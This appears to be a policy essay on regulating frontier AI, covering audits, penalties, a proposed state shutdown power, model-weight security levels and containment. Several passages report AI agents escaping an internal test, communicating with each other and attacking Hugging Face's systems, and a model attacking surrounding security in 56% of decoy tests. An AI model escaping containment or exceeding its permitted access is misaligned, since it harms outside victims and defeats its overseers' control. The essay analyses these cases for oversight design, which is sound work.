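Officials can interview people and inspect premises when they investigate certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Articles 91 to 93 give them no similar right to visit when they investigate the model itself. A recall removes a model from the European market but doesn't stop its developer using it internally in California. Internal use can also be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

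### The Commission's first requests

The Commission began using these powers within a month. Mondaq dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative before August, but the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

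One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests on the two subjects. Mondaq says these were the companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If so, the number that had to answer questions about safety isn't public and may be much smaller.

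The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and the requests did not establish that any company had broken the law, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted. By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a formal evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine under these articles. Four months is too short a time to judge the law, and developers also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

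### American audit duties

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to build in the ability to shut a model down. The penalty for a violation that caused serious harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

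SB 53, which he signed a year later, began with a weaker audit duty that would have applied from 2030. Legislators removed it to answer the bill's opponents, according to the committee's analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

The remaining duties are mostly to write things down and be honest about them. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how much outside evaluators helped assess each new model, but it can apparently comply by reporting that they had little or no role. It can still change the framework, even to weaken it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

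The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This sensibly protects honest mistakes, but the state needs internal records to show that a statement was unreasonable, and SB 53 gives it no routine right to inspect them.

New York's RAISE Act is similar in scope. The main differences from the EU and California are in the deadlines and fines:

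| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Developers of very large models, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year |
| What outsiders check | Whatever the Commission decides to evaluate | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |
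| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar to California's law, but the Illinois law also requires annual audits from 2028. It will be the first real American test of compulsory audits for frontier developers, unless California acts sooner.

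A federal law, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, could set one rule for the whole country, but President Trump opposes slowing AI development. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and campaigns for stronger AI rules, thinks Congress doesn't yet have the votes to override a presidential veto of rules like those California is considering. For now, American developers mainly face state laws, whose penalties are small compared with the developers' revenue.

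### How large a penalty has to be

A fine deters a company from breaking a rule if the expected penalty, roughly the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A penalty of $1 million would be about 26 minutes' revenue, treating a dollar as equal to a euro.

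| Chance of detection | Expected cost at the EU maximum | Expected cost with a €1 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €6 million | €10,000 |
| 10% | €60 million | €100,000 |
| 50% | €300 million | €500,000 |
| 100% | €600 million | €1 million |

Now suppose the firm could earn an extra €50 million by skipping some safety tests and releasing a model a month early. The EU maximum would make this unprofitable if the chance of detection were above about 8%. The capped penalty wouldn't make it unprofitable even if the firm were certain to get caught.

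California's cap applies to each violation, so the attorney general could seek a larger total penalty by counting every false statement or missed report separately. But offsetting a gain of €50 million would require proving 50 violations, and a court might treat a single decision to skip tests as one violation.

The EU figures are also too optimistic, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the developer expected a fine of €120 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 42%. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A team that size can't watch every developer closely, so the chance of detection will depend heavily on whistleblowers, complaints and outside evaluators.

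Better detection matters much more where fines are large. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% would add €60 million to the expected fine at the EU maximum, but only €100,000 under California's cap. California could therefore hire excellent auditors and still have little effect through fines alone.

Companies also care about their reputation, lawsuits and the risk that a court will restrict their work, any of which could cost more than a fine. Many safety failures come from neglect rather than a decision to break a rule. The prospect of a large fine can still help there, because it gives managers a reason to spend money on monitoring before anything goes wrong.

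### Where governments have required algorithm audits

New York City already requires audits of a simpler kind of AI. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 and rise to at most $1,500 for later violations, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

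Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these numbers. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that a manager's final say exempts it. An audit that revealed a disparity could help a rejected candidate sue, so employers had a reason to interpret the law narrowly and publish nothing.

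The city did little to look for violations. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so they seldom have grounds to complain. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, staff failed to direct three-quarters of the calls to the right place.

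The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might be lawful, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. It suggests the department lacked the skill or the will to enforce the law.

Regulators of frontier AI would avoid some of these problems. There are only a few large developers, and they are well known, so a regulator would notice a missing audit. But developers could still exploit other definitions, as New York's employers could with "substantially assist". For example, a developer might decide that an incident was not critical, or that an updated model was not different enough to need a new assessment.

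The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Fines for breaking the law can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Auditors can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and they can't have sold the company certain other services in the previous 12 months. If an audit isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will respond.

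Compliance with the duty to publish was far better than in New York. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and audit reports on the largest platforms began to appear in late 2024. Many included negative findings, so auditors were willing to criticise the clients who had chosen and paid them.

The reports were much less useful on the hardest questions. The DSA requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children. Those words had no agreed test, and auditors often relied on definitions and benchmarks that the platform had supplied. Some auditors also declined to draw conclusions on matters that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones the public cared about most. AI auditors would face the same difficulty if the law required developers to keep risks "acceptable"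 but let developers define the word.

The Commission imposed the best-known DSA penalty so far without depending on these audits. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a deficient record of advertisements and barriers to researchers. It had opened the case two years earlier, before the first audit reports existed. Yearly audits can keep a company meeting its routine duties, but the Commission still needed its own investigators for a contested case.

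### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used existing law to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He brought two claims, neither directly under SB 53, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its work and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported an allegation that OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. An auditor could check a claim of constant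 oversight against the company's logs.

Using consumer law this way could make voluntary promises much easier to enforce, since a company that broke one could be taken to court. It might also encourage companies to promise less, by replacing specific claims that would be legally risky, such as "We monitor every agent at all times", with vague ones that are almost impossible to disprove, such as "we take safety seriously".

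The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an old legal doctrine covering conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society. American courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. A California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. Bonta's claim depends partly on harm that could have happened, so OpenAI may argue that risk alone is not a nuisance.

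Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. These were not all confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. But the public could not have learned the total from SB 53's incident reports, which shows how much more an investigator can learn by asking for everything.

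OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The safeguards and reports may persuade a judge that the company has improved, but they don't address the allegation that its earlier statements were misleading.

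The fines would be minor unless the court counted violations broadly. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint, the fines would total $400,000. More importantly, the state has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

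A court order could require better monitoring or outside checks, which no Californian regulator can currently impose on a developer. But litigation is slow, and a judge would have to choose technical safeguards with help from experts paid by the two sides. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

A coalition of 15 states also demanded more information from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

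### The proposed shutdown power

The proposals in California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would give the state most of the powers it lacks. Licensed auditors would continuously check whether developers met state standards. Wiblin explains that companies would have to prove they were complying, and that if they couldn't, a court could bar them from developing further models until they did. The report also proposes a power to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

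According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), companies would have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. They would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, which would clearly include an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Two days is rarely enough to establish why an AI agent misbehaved. METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand the Hugging Face attack and still couldn't answer some of the main questions. An early report could therefore describe just what happened and what remained unknown, with a fuller account to follow. SB 53 already lets companies amend their reports. The greater risk is that officials would miss a serious report among hundreds of minor ones, so they would need a quick way to rank them.

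The shutdown power would be a last resort. Developers would first have to build and test their own ways of stopping a model. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* explains that these methods would include halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, in coordination with the cloud companies whose computers run the model. Independent evaluators would check whether the model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and whether an outsider could seize the controls.

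If a company failed or refused to contain an emergency, the state could step in. UA.News describes the main conditions:

- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.
- The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it.
- Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order when the danger had passed.
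- After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

The requirement to use the least restrictive measure would help protect a model's other users when officials intervene. If agents running on a widely used model started attacking power companies, a complete shutdown would also disrupt hospitals that use the model to summarise patient records. Officials might be able to stop the attack by cutting the agents' internet access while leaving the hospitals' service running, but only if the developer had built and tested separate controls in advance.

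A shutdown order also has to reach every copy of the model. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that this would be hard once a model is running on independent outside servers. The power would therefore work best on models running on computers that the developer owns or rents from cooperative cloud companies. It would do very little about weights that a thief had already copied or the developer had published for download.

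Wiblin expects companies that sue to rely on three arguments. One is due process, the constitutional rule that the government must normally give people a fair hearing before it takes their property or stops their business. American courts allow officials to act first in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. California's proposal would likewise let officials act first and companies challenge them in court straight afterwards. The proposal would be more vulnerable to a due process challenge if judges thought officials had used the power without a real emergency.

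Companies could also argue that California was regulating business outside its borders. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. An order to stop training a model in a Texas data centre would go further than a condition on sales in California, so the ruling doesn't settle whether California could issue one.

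Free speech may be a bigger problem for the reporting duties than for the shutdown power. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and other controversial content. Judges may treat a factual report of a security failure differently from a statement of opinion about speech. Drafters could improve a reporting law's chances in court by asking for facts, such as when an agent escaped and which systems it entered, and not for the company's views.

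Officials would still have to decide what counted as compelling evidence, perhaps within hours and while the developer disputed every point. But unlike the federal action against Anthropic's models in June, California's proposal would set out in advance the grounds for a shutdown, its limits and the right of appeal. A badly advised governor could still order an unnecessary shutdown, or wait too long because the economic cost was obvious and the danger uncertain.

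None of this was law in early December 2026. Johnson reported that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the strongest rules might not get that much support even though Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats. A bill in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended, but Becerra would first have to call the session.

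## Information-security mandates

Security belongs with auditing because a stolen model runs without the safeguards that an auditor approved. Running a stolen model also costs far less than building one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the cost of using such a model at under half a cent per 750 words, approximately. The report also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

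Tampering can make an audit worthless too. If an attacker secretly alters the weights after the audit, customers will be using a different model from the one the auditor examined. Auditors can detect this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and checking it again later. The fingerprint doesn't help if the attacker corrupted the training data before the audit, because the auditor will have fingerprinted a compromised model.

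### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
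| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company can reach SL1 largely through ordinary good practice, such as using a modern cloud provider, updating its software, requiring a second proof of identity at login and giving staff access only to what they need.

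At SL2, a company applies basic security measures everywhere. It keeps the weights encrypted on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy. Outsiders review its security, and it rewards people who report flaws. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker may already be inside. Few people can access the weights, and they do so through software that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and a well-funded outside team regularly tests the security by trying to break in.

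At SL4, critical points can no longer rely on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware. Specialised hardware limits how quickly data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours, but a limit of 100 kilobytes a second would stretch that to more than seven months. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps the weights protected even while a chip is using them.

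At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Everyone who enters the room is supervised, the company accepts hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers, and executives may need personal protection.

Each level includes the protections of the ones below it. The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped nine attacks in ten, two layers would let through one attack in 100 and four would let through one in 10,000. These figures hold only if the layers are independent; if one administrator can switch off all four, they count as a single layer.

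RAND describes these lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so if a law required only "SL4", companies and auditors would argue about what that meant. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but much less on the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and whether limits on outgoing data would severely hamper legitimate work.

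### What stopping a state would take

Bengio and colleagues demand security that could withstand state hackers, which could mean either SL4 or SL5. SL4 should stop most of the operations that leading states can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the few operations those states care about most, which would probably include stealing a model that could transform military power. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible and gave no date for reaching it, but thought some of the work could take years and would probably need help from national security agencies.

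*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed draft plan for reaching SL5, written for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit effort that includes engineers from AI developers and data-centre companies as well as government specialists. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding that they need it.

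Under the draft, developers would train, study and use their most sensitive models on a network cut off from the outside world. The weights would stay in smaller enclaves, each inside a single building, where only approved software could run. A physical limit on the enclave's connection would prevent anyone from sending the weights out in bulk, so staff would have to use encrypted drives to move large amounts of data by hand.

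That could seriously disrupt training runs that span several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. As a speculative example, the draft suggests exchanging them once a day on physical drives, but it says training across sites might become impossible. SL5 would also require AI chips to provide certain protection themselves. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor for this protection, and manufacturers need years to add such features.

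Nobody appears to have published an estimate of SL5's full cost or of how much it would slow research. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks full-scale, government-owned facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He would start with small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch.

The evidence on lost research speed is mainly expert opinion. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-leader, warned that dividing up information as intelligence agencies do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She also said that government clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its technical staff are not American citizens, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She has good access to developers' security teams, but they have an interest in describing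 strict security as unworkable.

Companies are unlikely to pay for this level of protection on their own. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, each extra layer costs much more than the last, while the benefits go largely to society. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, which would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on their present course will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, when a stolen model could be most valuable.

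These long lead times are a problem for rules that take effect automatically when a model becomes dangerous. If a law demanded SL5 only at that point, no developer could comply for years. Legislators would have to require suitable buildings and chips well in advance, and accept that the money spent on them might be wasted.

### What the rules require now

Current rules require much less. The EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, requires them to name the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3. A company that expects attacks by states must also account for them.

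The code also lists specific measures. A signatory should keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, restrict access to them and screen the staff who have access. The company can substitute other measures if they achieve the same aim. This flexibility makes sense in a field that changes quickly, but somebody competent has to judge whether the substitute is as good.

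California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with weak protections could apparently comply if it described them accurately and kept them in place. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. If the yearly audits in Illinois's law cover security, they could become the first compulsory check in the US on whether such descriptions are true.

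### What companies claim

Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as those of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. The security part of ASL-3 protects against theft by attackers who don't work for a state, according to ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, which summarizes an earlier version of the policy. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of disloyal employees it had to stop under ASL-3.

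Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could help experts design new biological weapons and for models that could automate AI research. For the biological-weapons models, it commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the AI-research models, it commits itself only to ambitious projects to develop better security.

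OpenAI describes its security controls but does not rate them on RAND's scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports stronger isolation, network controls and monitoring for training, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company strengthened its protection of model weights. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned in 2025 to apply only SL2 to a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, though it may have raised the level since. Thiergart estimated unofficially in May 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, and that some were much lower.

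Outsiders have publicly verified very little of this. Leading developers hold SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, for which outside auditors check that a company operates recognised security controls. These audits don't establish that a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal a model. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy called for independent testing of its ASL-3 security, with the findings going to management. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found serious flaws, but they did not check the repairs. No outsider appears to have published confirmation that a frontier developer meets any of RAND's security levels.

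### How a security audit works

A security audit, unlike a model evaluation, examines who could steal or alter the model, what would stop them, and whether anyone would notice. An auditor could do much of this work without querying the model.

The auditor might begin by comparing the company's written rules with its computer settings. Suppose the policy allows 12 people to read the weights, but the access system lists 40 accounts, two of which belong to former employees. The auditor has found a serious fault without judging anyone's intentions. This kind of review suits SL2 particularly well because the main danger at that level is a gap that nobody has noticed.

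Settings can look correct and still fail under attack, so auditors also need intrusion tests, in which a team tries to break in with the company's permission and within agreed limits. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The tests should include attacks by people who already have an employee's access. Five testers' failure to steal the weights in a month is only slight evidence that 1,000 state-backed experts would fail in three years.

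Testing a claim of SL4 security takes experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, which few private auditors have. Nevo proposes that American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA, run these tests every quarter. The agencies could imitate a hostile state far better than a commercial firm, but they would also learn a lot about a company's defences, which might worry its foreign customers.

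Insiders may not have to break in. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. To assess this risk, an auditor could check how the company screens staff and whether one person acting alone can export the weights. The auditor could also pick ten past security alerts at random and trace what happened after each one, because alerts offer little protection if nobody investigates them.

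The auditor also has to account for every copy of the weights, including backups, versions saved during training and copies on a cloud provider's or customer's machines. As RAND points out, a thief can bypass a well-defended main copy by stealing a less secure one. The auditor can compare the company's register of copies with scans of its storage and records of large transfers, then investigate any copy that appears in only one of them.

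Even a good audit of weight security leaves out the company's research ideas. A follow-up RAND study explains that these are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Thiergart notes that a valuable secret may be just a couple of lines of code. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of two terabytes for months would not stop an engineer from remembering those lines.

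### Letting auditors in safely

Giving an auditor access to a model adds another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. An auditor who works for several developers is a particularly attractive target. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to control how auditors work, but most ways of doing so also make audits slower or less independent.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The material stays there, so a break-in at the auditor's office wouldn't expose it. But the auditors can't easily use their own tools or re-check a detail when they write the report. The company can also see which documents they ask for, and may guess what they suspect.

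Restricting this access to a few team members further reduces the risk of a leak, but their colleagues then have to rely on their account, so nobody else can catch a misreading. If the company chooses the members, it can exclude the most sceptical. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This would let auditors cover more material, but they would have to trust that the summary left out nothing important. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed how easily people who rely on a model can miss its mistakes.

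Clearances reduce the risk from auditors themselves. Under the draft from Thiergart and colleagues, anyone entering a secure area without an escort would need the highest of five private clearance levels, which involves interviews with the person and their referees. An auditor without that clearance would need an escort, and employees may not speak freely in front of an escort from their own company. A developer that did its own vetting could also delay or reject an auditor it found difficult.

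A public body could vet auditors once for all developers, which would remove that conflict of interest. But US government security clearances are slow and normally require citizenship, so they could exclude many foreign specialists from an already small field.

Protected computing avoids some of these problems. The auditor sends a test to the developer's secure machines and gets back the results, but never holds the weights. Confidential computing can also provide evidence of which software ran. But a study of a model's internals can produce enormous amounts of data, and the limit that stops a thief from taking the weights would also stop the auditor from taking that data. In the draft's enclaves, all software must be tested and signed before it runs, so an auditor who had a new idea during an audit could wait days to try it.

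Evaluators already struggle with usage caps and short deadlines, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that they often have to share a single connection to a model with other testers. A company that insists on a slow procedure for security reasons should have to give the auditor correspondingly more time, so that the added security doesn't make the audit worse.

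Auditors need good security too. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for riskier evaluations. This is a reasonable request, but the controls could be expensive for a small non-profit, so whoever funds audits should probably pay for them as well.

### Containment as a security duty

Conventional security mostly aims to keep intruders out. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly escaped companies' test environments, and developers had to put more effort into containing their own models. Such an escape can harm victims much as an ordinary cyberattack would, whether or not a person planned it.

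OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Path to Astra*. If so, the agents in its internal hacking test had weaker safeguards than its customers' agents. Developers have a reason to switch off some safeguards during such tests, but doing so makes the barriers around the test more important.

OpenAI used its training pause after the attack to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. On 28 August, with new safety and security requirements in place, it restarted the large training run it had held back. Campus Technology lists isolated test environments and restrictions on network and tool access among the new rules for work on Astra and other models with advanced hacking ability.

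Many of these controls would also stop a disloyal employee from sending out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues classify AI models that act against their developers as a kind of insider threat, and expect defences against them to overlap substantially with defences against states. But their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to such models. Unlike a human insider, an AI agent can run as thousands of copies at once, and it often needs access to code and tools to do its job. The agents in OpenAI's test also found a way to communicate, so developers have to isolate agents from each other as well as from the internet.

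Training models to behave better would reduce the number of escape attempts. OpenAI used decoys to test whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The company treats rapid detection and containment as a second layer of defence in case training fails.

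A containment duty could require a developer to show, before starting a dangerous test, that the agents have no unapproved route out of the test environment and that someone can stop them quickly. The developer would also have to store the logs where the agents can't alter them. An auditor could check for unapproved routes by running a harmless program inside the environment and seeing whether it can reach an outside computer. The EU's code already lists isolated environments for models among its security measures. The duty should also apply to outside evaluators, who run some of the same tests.

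Containment may work less well as models improve. Thiergart thinks no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people, and that containment is meant to buy time for better solutions. A regulator that accepted this view would treat a successful containment test as valid only for the model tested, and would want another test for each more capable successor.

### Secrecy, small developers and open models

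Developers can use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing facts. SB 53 lets them redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other reasons. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the stated reason was genuine, but customers and journalists can't.

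Strict security could also make whistleblowing harder. Under the plan from Thiergart and colleagues, staff with the most access would face intensive monitoring and restrictions that continued after they left. If a company also compartmentalised information, fewer employees would know enough to recognise that something was wrong. The dismissals at OpenAI in October showed how disputes over rules on sensitive information can arise when staff talk to outside evaluators. A security mandate should therefore state clearly that confidentiality agreements don't prevent anyone from reporting to a regulator, and preferably say the same about reporting to accredited auditors.

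Much of what the public needs to know about a company's security would be little help to an attacker. A company could publish which attackers it aims to stop, who tested its defences and when, whether the testers started with an employee's access, and what they concluded. It could give its network plans and unrepaired faults to the board and the regulator, then publish a summary of the faults after fixing them. RAND published long lists of recommended protections, partly because it thought policymakers couldn't assess companies' security without a shared understanding of what the measures achieve.

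The burden on small developers is a strong objection to a uniform mandate. Few start-ups could afford the specialised hardware and permanent guards that SL4 requires, and most of their models would not justify them. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. But size alone is a poor test of which developers need strict security, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if a small company built it.

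It would be better to base the requirement on what a model can do and help small developers meet it. They already get much of SL1 from their cloud providers, and they might be able to rent stronger protection too. Nevo suggests that his pilot facilities could also house, in an emergency, a model found to be dangerous only after training, so a small company could secure it without having built its own high-security facility in advance.

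Open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download, so they can't also be required to keep the weights secret. SB 53's security requirement therefore covers only unreleased weights, and the EU's code drops the security duty once a developer has published the weights. The code also exempts models that are less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

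A future law that required SL4 for every model above some capability threshold, with no such exception, would effectively ban open release above that threshold. A ban might be justified for a model that gave substantial help with biological weapons. But open models let researchers examine the weights without asking a company's permission, which is one of the few reliable ways around the access problems that auditors face elsewhere. Legislators should weigh that benefit and decide explicitly whether to ban open release, instead of letting a ban follow from a security rule.

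Developers of open models still need to protect them until release, because an attacker could steal a model before testing is finished or tamper with it so that every download contains a hidden flaw. On release, developers can publish the fingerprint of the version the auditor examined, so that users can check that they have the same one.

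## Licensing exceptionally capable models

Most AI laws let a developer train and release a model unless an official steps in, but a licensing law makes the developer wait for official approval. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable future systems, and this is the most disputed part of their proposals. China already has something close to licensing for public AI services. The United States has no such law, but its government used export controls to much the same effect for 18 days in June 2026.

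### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a legislature requires a licence to release any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. The process might work like this:

1. The developer's tests show that a model has reached the threshold, or is too close for the developer to rule it out. The developer now has to apply.
2. In its application, the developer specifies the exact version of the model, its safeguards, the tools it can use and the customers it is for.
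3. The developer submits its evidence, including test results, records of incidents during internal use, and an argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. An auditor chosen by the regulator repeats the most important tests and looks for anything the developer left out.
5. The regulator approves the release, refuses it, or approves it for fewer customers or uses, and gives written reasons.
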